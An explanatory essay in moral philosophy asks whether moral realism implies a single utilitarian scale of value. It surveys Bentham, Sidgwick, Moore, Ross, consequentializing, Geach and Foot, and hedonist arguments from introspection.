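# Moral realism and the single scale of value: what the view commits its defenders to

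## What does it mean to treat morality as a single scale of value?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Moral realists agree on little else. They dispute which acts are wrong, what makes them wrong, and whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Some realists also hold a much more definite view of morality: that there is one correct measure of how good the world is, that every way history could go has a number on that measure, and that morality is nothing more than raising the number. The units of this supposed scale are sometimes called "utility points", an informal term that doesn't come from any founding text.

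The view that morality is a single scale of value comes from utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed between the 1780s and the early twentieth century. In *Modern utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Broome defines utilitarianism as the view that one should do whatever will bring about the greatest amount of good. This definition contains several ideas, and much of the argument over the single scale is about which of them a person has accepted.

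### Basic terms

Realists take moral sentences at face value, as claims that purport to report facts and are true if they get those facts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares a claim about Nigel's obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. For some philosophers, accepting that some moral claims are true in this sense is enough to make someone a realist. The definition above also requires that moral facts be independent of opinion. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, illustrates this independence with a committee that votes unanimously that a bomb is safe. The bomb will still go off, and agreeing that an act is right likewise doesn't make it right.

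A moral fact can be independent of opinion and still depend on minds. Kicking a dog is wrong largely because it hurts the dog, and pain is a mental event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives this as one reason for caution about the word "mind-independent". The realist denies that kicking dogs would stop being wrong if everyone came to approve of it.

An outcome is a complete way the world's history could go, including past, present and future. If Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, the outcome is the whole history in which she does so, and the purchase is part of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* likewise counts an act among its own consequences. Counting the act as part of the outcome lets someone say that a lie makes an outcome worse simply by being a lie.

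An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, as distinct from a theory of what one ought to do. A well-known case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* shows the difference. A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy man who has come in for routine tests has organs that would save them all. Many people accept the axiological claim that five survivors and one death is a better outcome than one survivor and five deaths, but still reject the claim that the surgeon ought to operate, or even may.

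Welfare is how well a life, or a stretch of it, goes for the one who lives it. A mother who works nights for years to pay for her son's schooling may raise his welfare and lower her own. Her life may be admirable even if it has not gone well for her.

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it brings about. A dental filling has only instrumental value, because people get one to relieve or prevent toothache. An evening of music with friends plausibly has final value, and it may also have instrumental value if the friends sleep better afterwards. Defenders of the single scale hold that only welfare has final value, and that laws, inventions and customs matter because of the welfare they lead to.

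### Three things called "utility"

In *Lessons from economics*, Broome says that the ambiguity of the word "utility" has done damage, first in economics and more recently in philosophy.

Treating morality as a single scale of value can mean measuring value by welfare. Economists often write the value of a state of society as a function of individual utilities, W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where uᵢ is how well off person i is. They call the function utilitarian if it is the plain sum u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

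Utility can also mean a number that represents someone's preferences. One thing then has more utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. In *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, Friedman explains that saying an apple has more utility for someone than an orange means that, given the choice, she will take the apple. Such numbers describe what people choose, but what people choose can be bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism gives the example of a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is beer, when it is strong acid. Drinking it ranks high among his preferences but would be disastrous for his welfare.

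Preference and welfare can differ even when nobody is misinformed. Suppose, to adapt an example of Broome's, that the goodness of someone's day is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy, so that two hours are twice as good for her as one. She may still prefer one hour for certain to a coin toss between two hours and none. In the standard theory of choice under risk, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its results, weighted by their probabilities. If zero hours have a utility of zero, her preference means that two hours must have less than twice the utility of one. These utilities reflect her dislike of risk, so they do not measure how good her day is. The economist Kenneth Arrow warned in 1951 that such utilities have no special ethical significance. Others, notably John Harsanyi, still used them to measure people's good.

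Lastly, utility can be the value of an outcome as a whole. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, the option that "maximizes utility" is the one that produces the largest amount of good. Utility points are units of this. They are not units of anyone's preference satisfaction, and they coincide with units of welfare only if the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, which is a substantive claim that many philosophers reject. (Bentham's own usage was different again. By the utility of a thing he meant its tendency to produce good, which is close to the ordinary English "usefulness".)

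### Five claims and an example

The single-scale view combines five claims.

1. Realism: there are objective moral truths.
2. Outcomes only: right and wrong depend only on how good outcomes are.
3. One number: a single number ranks all outcomes, and the better outcome always has the higher number.
4. Sum: that number is the sum of the welfare in the outcome.
5. Impartiality: everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live.

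The entry on consequentialism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides classical utilitarianism more finely, into eleven claims. Most pairs of those claims are logically independent, so a theorist can consistently accept one and reject the other. The five claims here are also largely independent, except that calling the number a sum of welfare requires accepting that there is a number.

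Suppose a town council has money for either a clinic or a reservoir. Ana and Ben live in the town now. Cleo will be born there in a hundred years, whichever the council builds. The choice affects only these three people. The figures are units of welfare.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Reservoir | 1 | 1 | 16 | 18 |

On the single-scale view as utilitarians usually hold it, the council ought to build the reservoir because it scores one point higher than the clinic. Building the clinic would be wrong even if the councillors, Ana, Ben and everybody else alive thought otherwise.

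Without impartiality, the verdict can easily change. A council that counts only living people compares 8 with 2 and builds the clinic. Even discounting Cleo's welfare by slightly more than one seventh, because she lives later, is enough to put the clinic ahead.

Someone can also keep impartiality and a single number while denying that the number is a sum of welfare. On what Derek Parfit called "the priority view", a gain matters more when the person who gets it is worse off, though Broome observes that economists had long treated this idea as their standard account of the value of equality. A simple version takes the square root of each person's welfare before adding. The clinic then scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 and the reservoir 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. This is still impartial in Broome's sense, since the totals would stay the same if Ana and Cleo swapped places. Using the average instead of the total would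 not change the ranking here, because the two can disagree only when the number of people varies.

Suppose the clinic would relieve pain and the reservoir would give Cleo a life full of friendship and learning, and these goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Then the table can't be filled in accurately, because there is no single number for each outcome's value and so no sum. A council that still judges by outcomes alone has no best outcome to aim at. Some consequentialists accept this and conclude that certain moral dilemmas have no resolution.

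Someone who rejects "outcomes only" can accept every value in the table and still disagree about what the council should do. For example, if the council promised Ana and Ben a clinic, it ought to keep its word even though the reservoir is still the better outcome by a point. A defender of "outcomes only" can reply that the broken promise is itself a bad part of the outcome. If it takes off two points, the reservoir falls to 16 and the clinic becomes the better outcome.

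Whoever makes this reply has given up the claim that value is a sum of welfare, because a broken promise is not a loss of welfare. The reply may also fail. If the council could stop two neighbouring councils from breaking their promises by breaking its own, the outcome with the breach would contain fewer broken promises, yet many people would still tell the council to keep its promise. The entry on consequentialism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about the surgeon. If the five patients are dying because someone tried to murder them, cutting up the healthy man leaves fewer killings overall, and most people still think it wrong. Some consequentialists answer by letting each agent rank outcomes from his or her own standpoint, giving more weight to that agent's own killings and broken promises. This fits the common verdict, but it means there is no longer a single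 ranking of outcomes for everybody.

Realism differs from the view's other claims because dropping it changes no figure or ranking. A person who thinks there are no objective moral truths can still care about the sum and vote for the reservoir. But she cannot say that a councillor who fully understands the table and votes for the clinic has got a moral fact wrong. Realism does not depend on the single scale either, since many realists reject it.

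The single-scale view is about the value of outcomes, so a defender of all five claims must still decide what, if anything, the council is required to do. She might say that it must choose the best outcome, as classical utilitarians thought, or only that it must choose a good enough one. Or she might be a scalar utilitarian, who holds that acts are only better or worse, and that none is ever required or forbidden. Despite the similar name, this differs from the single-scale view because it is about acts rather than outcomes. A scalar utilitarian would say that the reservoir is better than the clinic by one point, but not that the council has a duty to choose it.

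The single scale also leaves open whether actual or expected outcomes determine if an act is wrong. Suppose Alice's runaway dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly, if actual outcomes matter, but she did nothing wrong if what matters is what she could reasonably have expected.

Treating morality as a single scale of value does not require people to calculate before they act. Most utilitarians hold that total value determines which acts are right, but deny that calculating it is a good way to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws an analogy with golf balls, which obey the laws of physics even though golfers do not calculate the forces before they putt. The objection that nobody could calculate all the consequences of an act therefore does not apply to most utilitarians, although it does raise the question of how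 often anyone can know which act was right.

### One scale is not one ingredient

People sometimes object that life contains many good things, but a single scale can accommodate that. In a decathlon, athletes compete in ten different events and finish with one score, because scoring tables turn metres and seconds into points. Throwing a javelin and running 1,500 metres are still different activities. A scale of value could work the same way, with friendship, knowledge and freedom from pain each contributing points at some rate of exchange.

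There can be several kinds of value within welfare or outside it. Welfare has several components if friendship, achievement and understanding make a life go well, as pleasure does. This is compatible with all five claims. Even hedonists, who recognise only pleasure and pain, have two components to weigh, since the absence of pain is not itself pleasure. There can also be goods outside welfare, such as beauty or people's getting what they deserve, whose value does not consist in making anyone's life go better. The value of an outcome might then be a weighted sum of welfare, beauty and desert. One number would still rank all outcomes, but it would no longer be a sum of welfare alone.

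A committee chose the decathlon's scoring tables and could have chosen different ones. The main difficulty for a realist about the scale of value is that she cannot treat the exchange rate between friendship and pain as anyone's choice. She has to hold that there is a correct rate, which people could get wrong.

### Bentham, Sidgwick and Moore

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) contains a procedure for assessing an act. For each person the act affects, one estimates the pleasures and pains it produces by their intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, along with the further pleasures and pains that follow from these. One then subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure for each person and adds up the results. This commits Bentham to measuring the value of an act with a single number, reached by addition. He also held that right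 and wrong depend only on outcomes, and in a stronger form than most later writers. The *Introduction* says that words such as "ought" and "right" have a meaning only when interpreted by the principle of utility. That makes moral claims into claims about happiness, which are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, so he counts as a deflationary sort of realist.

Bentham's record on impartiality is mixed. His formula "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one" treats people equally, but his list of things that make a pleasure more valuable includes nearness in time. He lists certainty separately, so he did not merely mean that distant pleasures are less sure to arrive. He may have been describing how people do value their pleasures, but the list as written gives more weight to nearer ones.

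Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, comes closest to holding all five claims. He assumes at the outset that in any circumstances there is something it is right to do, and that people can come to know what it is. By the greatest happiness he means the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, which he acknowledges assumes that every pleasure has a quantity that can be weighed against every other pleasure and every pain. He calls maximising a sum of things that have no common measure "a mathematical absurdity". He states more plainly than Bentham that the date at which a person lives is irrelevant to the value of that person's happiness, though effects on later people are less certain. He wants to maximise total rather than average happiness, so he would let a population grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reached its maximum.

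Sidgwick had two reservations. When two outcomes seem to contain equal total happiness, he preferred the one that distributes it more equally, which adds a small consideration beyond the total. He also never managed to show that it is irrational to put one's own happiness first, and this troubled him a good deal.

G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* appeared in 1903, was a firmer realist than either. He argued that goodness is not identical with pleasure or any other natural property, and that moral claims state a distinct kind of fact. He agreed that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and he thought that a good thing is good from every point of view, whoever enjoys it. But he counted beauty and knowledge as good alongside pleasure, and he denied that the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts. The entry on consequentialism in the Stanford Encyclopedia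 of Philosophy illustrates this principle, which Moore called organic unity, with crime and punishment. The crime and the criminal's pain are both bad, yet a world with the crime and its punishment may be better than a world with the crime alone. So Moore accepted realism, outcomes only, and a ranking of outcomes that is the same for everyone, but rejected the sum. Someone who follows him can still say which of two outcomes is better, but has to judge each as a whole rather than add up the welfare of the people in it.

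## Does moral realism imply a single scale?

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, and it leaves open what those truths are. A realist could hold that the only basic one is that people ought to raise total welfare, or that morality consists entirely of ten commandments. Realism would imply a single scale only if objective moral truths had to take the form of a ranking of outcomes, and several of the best-known realists have denied that they do.

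### Realists without the scale

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), was as firm a realist as Moore. He thought the basic moral truths were self-evident and independent of us, like the axioms of geometry. But he counted about seven basic duties, including duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, return kindnesses, avoid harming people and do good in general. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011), the simplest sort of consequentialist recognises only one duty, unlimited beneficence. For Ross, beneficence is one duty among several, and the others don't derive from it.

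Ross stated the disagreement precisely, using his opponents' units of good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Ross thought that the promise would still bind, and that only a much greater difference in value would justify breaking it. He could therefore accept every figure for how much good each act produces and still deny that those figures determine what one ought to do.

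When duties conflict, Ross thought, a person has to judge which is weightier in the circumstances. Although this resembles using a single scale, the person is weighing how strongly each duty binds rather than how much good each act would do, and Ross offered no formula for it. Peter Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, complained that this approach leads to lax conclusions, because Ross allowed that it might sometimes be right to punish an innocent man to save a nation. A utilitarian might agree with Ross about that case, but Ross reached his conclusion by letting the duty to consult the general interest outweigh a distinct duty to respect people's rights.

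Some Kantians, including Allen Wood, take the worth of persons to be an objective fact. Kant wrote that everything has either a price, meaning that something equivalent could replace it, or a dignity, meaning that nothing could. He thought that persons have dignity. On the single-scale view, every loss of welfare has a price in this sense, since an equal gain to somebody else makes up for it. Kant also thought that persons are ends to respect rather than ends to produce. A doctor respects her patient by telling him the truth about his illness, and she would not be respecting him if she lied so that two other doctors would be honest with their patients.

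T. M. Scanlon extended this thought beyond persons in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that valuing something often doesn't mean wanting more of it to exist. If a man betrays a friend to make several new ones, or to give other people more friends, nobody would take this as a sign of how much he values friendship. Valuing friendship mostly means seeing reasons to be loyal to the friends one has. Scanlon is a realist about such reasons and thinks a person can get them wrong.

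Moore came much closer to accepting a single scale. He believed in a single property of goodness and one ranking of outcomes for everybody. But he thought that some good things are not good for anyone, so welfare could not be the whole of value. He also held, in his principle of organic unity, that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. To use invented figures, if a crime has a value of −10, the criminal's suffering in punishment has a value of −4, and the fit between the two adds 6, the total is −8, which is better than the crime alone. Combinations can also be worse than their parts suggest. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, imagines a choice between producing one good thing and producing two others, each better by itself than the first. Producing the pair may still be the worse option if the two go badly together.

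Ross, Kant, Scanlon and Moore can't all be right, but none of them contradicts himself by believing in objective moral truths. Inferring a single scale of value from moral realism requires a further premise about value or duty.

### Rewriting duties as rankings

A consequentialist may answer that Ross had a ranking of outcomes all along. This answer relies on what philosophers call "consequentializing", which means taking a moral theory that seems to be about something other than outcomes and finding a ranking of outcomes on which the right act, by that theory, always has the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a believer who thinks that an act is right if God wills it, and that God wills obedience to the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can match all her verdicts by ranking any outcome in which the agent keeps the commandments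 above any in which he breaks one.

The recipe generalises the reply about the town council's broken promise by counting whatever makes an act wrong on the original theory as a bad feature of the outcome.

A duty not to kill is harder to fit on a single scale. Suppose Emil will murder two people unless Dora murders one, and Dora ought to refrain. The two possible outcomes are one murder by Dora and two murders by Emil.

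| | Murders by Dora | Murders by Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome B | 0 | 2 |

A ranking that matches Dora's duty has to put B above A. Giving each murder a large negative value produces the opposite ranking. At −100 per murder, A scores −100 and B scores −200, and a bigger penalty only widens the gap. A consequentialist could declare B the better outcome, but that ranking would conflict with Emil's duty if he faced the same pair. If he could bring about B by murdering two people, or A by holding back, in which case Dora would murder one, he ought not to murder anyone either. A ranking that matches his duty therefore has to put A above B, so no single ranking can match both duties.

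The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking. Suppose that everyone treats their own murders as ten times as bad as other people's. Dora then scores A, in which she murders one person, at −10 and B, in which Emil murders two, at −2. Emil scores A at −1 and B at −20, so each gives the higher score to the outcome in which they don't kill. But on this weighting, Dora should murder one person if Emil would otherwise murder eleven. Someone who thinks the duty not to murder is absolute needs an infinite penalty instead. S. Andrew Schroeder makes this point about a ban on lying in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017).

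Separate rankings for each agent may not be enough. Suppose Dora has already poisoned two people and can get the antidote only by murdering a third. On her own ranking she should do it, since she would end up with one victim instead of two. Most people who accept the original duty would still say she shouldn't. To match their judgment, the ranking must also vary with time, so that the murder Dora could commit now counts for more than the two she has already set in motion.

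Brown proves that a theory fits one complete ranking for everybody if and only if it meets three conditions. The first is that the same options are right whoever is choosing, and the case of Dora and Emil shows how a duty not to kill violates it. Brown's proof assumes that two people could face the same pair of complete histories, which he admits is unrealistic. A history in which Emil forces the choice on Dora is presumably not one in which Dora forces it on Emil. If no two people ever chose between the same outcomes, one ranking could in principle work for everyone. But it would be a strange ranking, because it would place two murders above one whenever the person choosing would have committed the one, and a bystander would have no evident reason to care about that.

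Brown considers the suggestion that everyone maximises the same thing, namely what is good relative to oneself, just as two runners in a race both want to win though only one can. Brown replies that this fails to pick out one ranking, because nothing Dora or Emil chooses will ever depend on how A-for-Dora compares with A-for-Emil. Rankings that disagree about that comparison therefore fit their duties equally well. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Nathan Robert Howard argues against Brown and others that duties of this kind are consistent with value that is the same for everyone. He builds the agent's point of view into outcomes, so that Dora's thought "I kill someone" picks out something different from "Dora kills someone". The items he ranks are therefore no longer simply ways the world's history could go.

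Brown's second condition is that in every situation at least one option is right. People will reject this if they think that violating a right is always wrong and that a person sometimes can't avoid violating one. James Dreier, who defends consequentializing, replies that a theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, with the first option above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first. Every option then ranks below another, so every option is wrong. But a circular ranking is hardly a scale, because we can't number the options so that each one has a higher number than the option it ranks above.

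The third condition is the least obvious. If one option is right and another wrong in some situation, then the wrong one can't become right in any other situation where the first is still available. Brown tests this on people who ask only for outcomes that are good enough. Suppose an act is right when it yields at least 80 per cent of the largest total welfare on offer. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. Now swap the option worth 120 for one worth 60. The threshold falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right alongside the one worth 100. No fixed ranking gives both results if the right act must always be a top-ranked one. (Someone who holds this view can still rank outcomes by total welfare. She just doesn't think that people must choose from the top.)

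Consequentializing comes close to making the single scale trivial if it requires only that, for every plausible moral theory and every agent, some ranking of outcomes matches the theory's verdicts. Dreier defends a claim of this sort and concludes that the difference between a consequentialist theory and its rival is like the difference between giving a temperature in Celsius and giving it in Fahrenheit. But if so, the rewriting does nothing for consequentialists in particular. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a Kantian can rewrite utilitarianism in the same way, by saying that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure.

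The single-scale view is a much stronger claim. It requires one ranking for all agents, ordered by total welfare. A ranking built to match Ross's verdicts would meet neither requirement, since it would penalize broken promises for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare, and some of the penalties would depend on who was choosing. It would also explain very little, because a ranking built from the verdicts can't be used to justify them. Ross and E. F. Carritt both argued that if a broken promise is a bad thing, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong.

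Some consequentializers try to avoid this circle by asking what each person ought to prefer. They argue that Dora bears a special responsibility for what she does, so she ought to prefer that Emil commit two murders rather than that she commit one, and that this is why she must refrain. Christopher Howard objects that this makes her reason sound like a wish to keep her hands clean, when the reason surely lies in the person she would be killing. Consequentializers can answer that respect for that person grounds the preference, but they would then be accepting much of the Kantian's view.

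### Is there such a thing as a good outcome?

Brown suggests that opponents of consequentialism can deny that there is any such thing as "the good" for everyone to maximise, and so avoid the odd-sounding claim that people sometimes ought not to do what is best. Geach, Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson had already argued for something similar, on the ground that "a good outcome", with nothing added, has no clear sense.

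Geach began with grammar. If a distant object is a red car, one person might see that it is red while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, and together they know that it is a red car. Nobody could learn that something is a good car by combining separate reports that it is good and that it is a car. "Good" is more like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, because what counts as big depends on the noun. Geach didn't think this made "good" ambiguous. "Square of" has one meaning, even though the square of 2 is double 2 and the square of 3 is triple 3.

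Geach thought the noun "event" is too empty to supply a standard for calling an event good or bad. Caesar's murder was bad for him as a living organism, a good end for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, and either a good or a bad deed by his killers. But Geach thought it senseless to ask whether the murder was a good or bad event. Thomson later argued similarly that whatever is good is good in some way, such as good for someone or good at something. On her view, an outcome may be good for Ana and bad for Ben, and there is no further question of whether it is simply good.

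In *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985), Foot granted that consequentialism has a hold even on those who reject it, because it seems that nobody could be right to prefer the worse of two states of affairs. She argued that we understand "the best state of affairs" only from inside morality, as what a benevolent person would want from among the things that justice permits. She thought there was "simply a blank" where consequentialists see a best state of affairs outside the virtues, by which the virtues can be judged.

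Neither Geach nor Foot was attacking objective morality. Geach believed that "good" describes things, and Nieswandt (2018), in *Peter Geach's Ethics*, notes that Geach's paper rejects both expressivism, on which moral judgements voice attitudes, and Moore's kind of realism. Foot told Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, that she turned to moral philosophy when news of the concentration camps reached Oxford in 1945. She thought that if moral judgements only express attitudes, there is no substance in telling a Nazi that he is wrong. She found the objectivity she wanted in particular virtues and vices. Aquinas counts talking too much as a vice, and when Foot asked a pupil why, the pupil gave a reason that someone could dispute, which was that a person who is always talking has no time to think. But Foot said she couldn't get her feet on the ground with "the best state of affairs".

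One consequentialist answer is that Geach's examples show only that "good" often needs a noun, which leaves room for uses where it doesn't, such as "Pleasure is good", which seems to make sense. Geach expected this answer and asked why anyone should assume that a peculiarly philosophical use of a word means anything.

A better answer supplies the standard that Geach found missing. Suppose a landslide hits an empty hillside instead of a village. Nobody has acted well or badly, but an informed and impartial person ought to prefer this outcome, and a consequentialist can say that being better consists in being what such a person ought to prefer. Geach's own paper leaves room for a standard of this kind, because near the end he says that one should expect a good world from a good Creator. If the word "world" has enough content to supply a standard, it is hard to see why "complete history of the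 world" would have too little. Foot, too, could agree that a benevolent person would be glad the landslide missed the village, but she denied that this preference keeps its authority when acting on it would be unjust.

Geach and Thomson both accept that things can be good for someone. A defender of the single scale can therefore also define the value of an outcome as the sum of what is good for Ana and what is good for Ben. This definition gives "the value of an outcome" a clear meaning, but she still has to persuade people that they ought to care about the sum.

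In his reply to Foot, Scheffler (1985) argued that a ban on killing one person to prevent two killings remains puzzling even for those who never speak of states of affairs. If killing is what we object to, it seems reasonable to want less of it. So the argument from language doesn't refute the scale, but it does show that a defender needs substantial argument before she can assume that everybody understands and cares about "the best outcome".

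### Utilitarians without moral facts

Some philosophers have accepted the scale while denying that there are moral facts. J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), but he allowed that clear-headed people might disagree in their "ultimate moral preferences". He appealed to generalised benevolence, a concern for everyone's happiness, which he didn't claim to prove but hoped enough of his readers shared. He aimed to set out the system that such people would want to live by and to clear away confused objections to it.

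R. M. Hare thought moral judgements were prescriptions, closer to commands than to descriptions, and that anyone who makes one must be willing to apply it to every similar case, including cases in which he is the one who suffers. *Moral Thinking* (1981) gives the example of a driver who wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. To judge morally whether to move it, the driver has to imagine fully what it would be like to be the cyclist. Hare argued that if he succeeds, he will acquire a preference about what should happen to him in the cyclist's place, as strong as the cyclist's own. He then weighs this against his preference for parking there, and the stronger preference decides his judgement. Repeated for everyone involved, this procedure favours whatever satisfies people's preferences most on balance.

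Critics have doubted that imagining a preference gives one a matching preference. But if Hare was right, he derived a form of utilitarianism from the logic of moral language and facts about what people want, without appealing to moral facts. His total is a sum of satisfied preferences, so its units are not utility points in the sense used here. Smart's version comes closer because he was mainly concerned with happiness. Foot, talking to Voorhoeve, grouped Hare with A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson as philosophers for whom morality is just the expression of an attitude. Hare would have protested that his theory left much less room for choice than theirs.

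### Better and worse without "ought"

Sidgwick was a realist about both value and duty, and Smart was a realist about neither. An intermediate position is that only value is objective. It came up in 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, in a debate that the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had opened with a defence of realism, *Morality is Objective*. One participant replied that he had stopped calling himself a moral realist and now preferred "axiological realist". He thought that some states of the world are objectively better than others, citing the goodness of pleasure and the badness of suffering, but he saw no basis for the further claim that anyone must or should do anything about it.

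This view resembles scalar utilitarianism, on which acts are better or worse but never required. However, a scalar utilitarian can say that there is more reason to do the better act, whereas an axiological realist who believes only in objective value need not accept that there are any objective reasons for acting.

The philosopher Richard Chappell replied with an argument he had once put to Alastair Norcross, the best-known scalar utilitarian, who seemed persuaded, at least that day. Either many kinds of value are on a par, including "hedonistic value" and "Nazi value", or one view of what is valuable is correct. An axiological realist has to accept the second option. Chappell then asked why reasons should be treated differently, since an account of reasons based on what is truly valuable is surely better than one with no connection to it.

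A user named JackM objected that this begs the question. He took Chappell to be saying that real value gives rise to real reasons because surely it does. The objection has some force, because calling one account of reasons better than another already assumes that there is something for them to get right, which the axiological realist doubts.

Chappell's argument still gives her reason to explain the difference. She could borrow an answer from another participant, Peter Wildeford, who held that all reasons depend on a person's goals. On this account, it may be a fact that one outcome is better, but only people who care about making things better have a reason to bring it about. Chappell replied to Wildeford that norms of evidence seem no less mysterious than norms of action. Anyone who thinks that past observations make some predictions more reasonable than others, whatever people want, has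 already accepted one kind of objective norm.

Much depends on what "better" means. If calling an outcome better means that people ought to prefer it, as many consequentializers hold, then the axiological realist has accepted an objective "ought" about preferences, and it would be odd to accept that but deny objective reasons for action. It is hard to believe that everyone ought to prefer that a child be pulled from a pond, while nobody has any reason to pull her out. If "better" means something else, the axiological realist must say what makes her ranking one of value, because a ranking can be objective without mattering, as when outcomes are ranked by the number of pebbles in them.

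So the step from objective value to objective reasons looks plausible, even if Chappell's argument doesn't prove it. But the single-scale view needs a larger step. Ross agreed that the goodness of an outcome gives people a reason to bring it about, since he counted beneficence among our duties. He thought a promise also gives them a reason to keep it.

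## Why do some realists derive a single scale from pleasure and pain?

Moral realism alone doesn't yield a single scale of value, but some realists think they can get the missing premises from experience. Anyone with a bad toothache seems to know, without any moral theory, that the pain is bad. Suppose this knowledge is secure, people know of no other good or evil as securely, and pain comes in amounts. Then the value of an outcome might simply be the pleasure in it minus the pain. The full argument has six steps.

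1. People are directly aware of pleasure as good and of pain as bad.
2. This awareness is more reliable than other moral intuitions.
3. So pleasure is objectively good and pain is objectively bad.
4. Nothing else has a comparable claim to final value.
5. Felt goodness and badness come in amounts.
6. So the value of an outcome is the sum of the pleasure in it minus the sum of the pain.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argued against this argument in a 2022 essay, calls it "meta-ethical hedonism". Hedonism here is the view that only pleasure and pain have final value. The argument is "meta-ethical" because it starts from claims about what moral facts are and how people could know them.

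### Goodness as a feeling

Sharon Hewitt's *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008) gives one of the most detailed versions of this view. Hewitt, who now publishes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, also defends it in her 2016 book *The Feeling of Value*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Hewitt thinks that enjoying food, being at peace and finding life meaningful all share one such quality, which only the word "goodness" describes accurately. Pain, fear and despair share the opposite quality. She calls the two "normative qualia". On her view, goodness is the first quality itself, not something separate that the feeling detects, so value depends on minds but not on opinion. She also holds that people get their concept of goodness from feeling it.

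Christine Korsgaard denies that pain is bad in this way. She thinks that pain consists of sensations people are inclined to fight, and she points out that lying down helps even though it doesn't change the sensations. Hewitt replies that pain normally has two parts, a stabbing or burning sensation and a feeling of badness. Patients on morphine often report that the pain is still there but that they no longer care about it. Some philosophers conclude that the pain was never bad in itself, whereas Hewitt concludes that the drug removed the feeling of badness and left the sensation.

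The morphine reports fit either account, since the drug might remove a felt badness or merely an urge to be rid of the sensation. The difference matters because if pleasant experiences have nothing in common except that people want them to continue, then a scale of pleasure measures preference rather than value.

Hewitt also has to answer Moore, who argued that a person can know that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. She replies that "good" often means good all things considered. The pleasure of heroin, she says, is good in itself, but the question seems open because heroin ruins lives. A torturer's enjoyment is a harder case, because many people think nothing about it is good, even before they count the victim's pain. If goodness is by definition the way pleasure feels, these people are contradicting themselves, like someone who calls a bachelor married, yet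 they seem at worst to be mistaken.

### Trusting introspection

Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, reaches a similar conclusion without making it true by definition. He begins by defining the reliability of a process as the probability that the beliefs it generates are true. If a process has generated 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of those beliefs should give it a 95.4 per cent chance of being true.

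Introspection, or attending to what an experience is like, is reliable about ordinary matters such as whether a sound seems loud. Sinhababu thinks that it also produces the belief that pleasure is good. He compares introspection to Galileo's telescope, which people had reason to trust about the moons of Jupiter because it had proved reliable about distant things on earth.

He thinks that no other source of moral belief is as reliable as introspection. Cultures have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible, so the processes that produce most moral beliefs must often produce false ones. He also gives an evolutionary argument for this conclusion. Since introspection supports the goodness of pleasure, and nothing reliable supports any other basic moral belief, he concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. He then suggests that pleasure and goodness are identical, as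 water and H₂O are. This identity would be a discovery about goodness, and someone who denied it would be wrong but not incoherent.

The telescope comparison has a weakness. A telescope shows a moon the same way it shows a ship, by gathering and bending light. Introspection can reveal that a sound seems loud because loudness is part of what hearing the sound is like. It can reveal the goodness of pleasure in the same way only if goodness is also part of what pleasure is like, which critics of the argument deny.

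### Feeling good and being good

For the sake of argument, Carlsmith grants most of what Hewitt and Sinhababu say about the mind, including that pleasures share a distinctive feel and that people are directly aware of it. He imagines a conversation with a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good, and that nobody could be wrong about this, but he doesn't accept that anyone has reason to promote it. He can accept that pleasure "feels good" without accepting that it "ought to be promoted" because the first describes an experience and the second is a claim about what to do.

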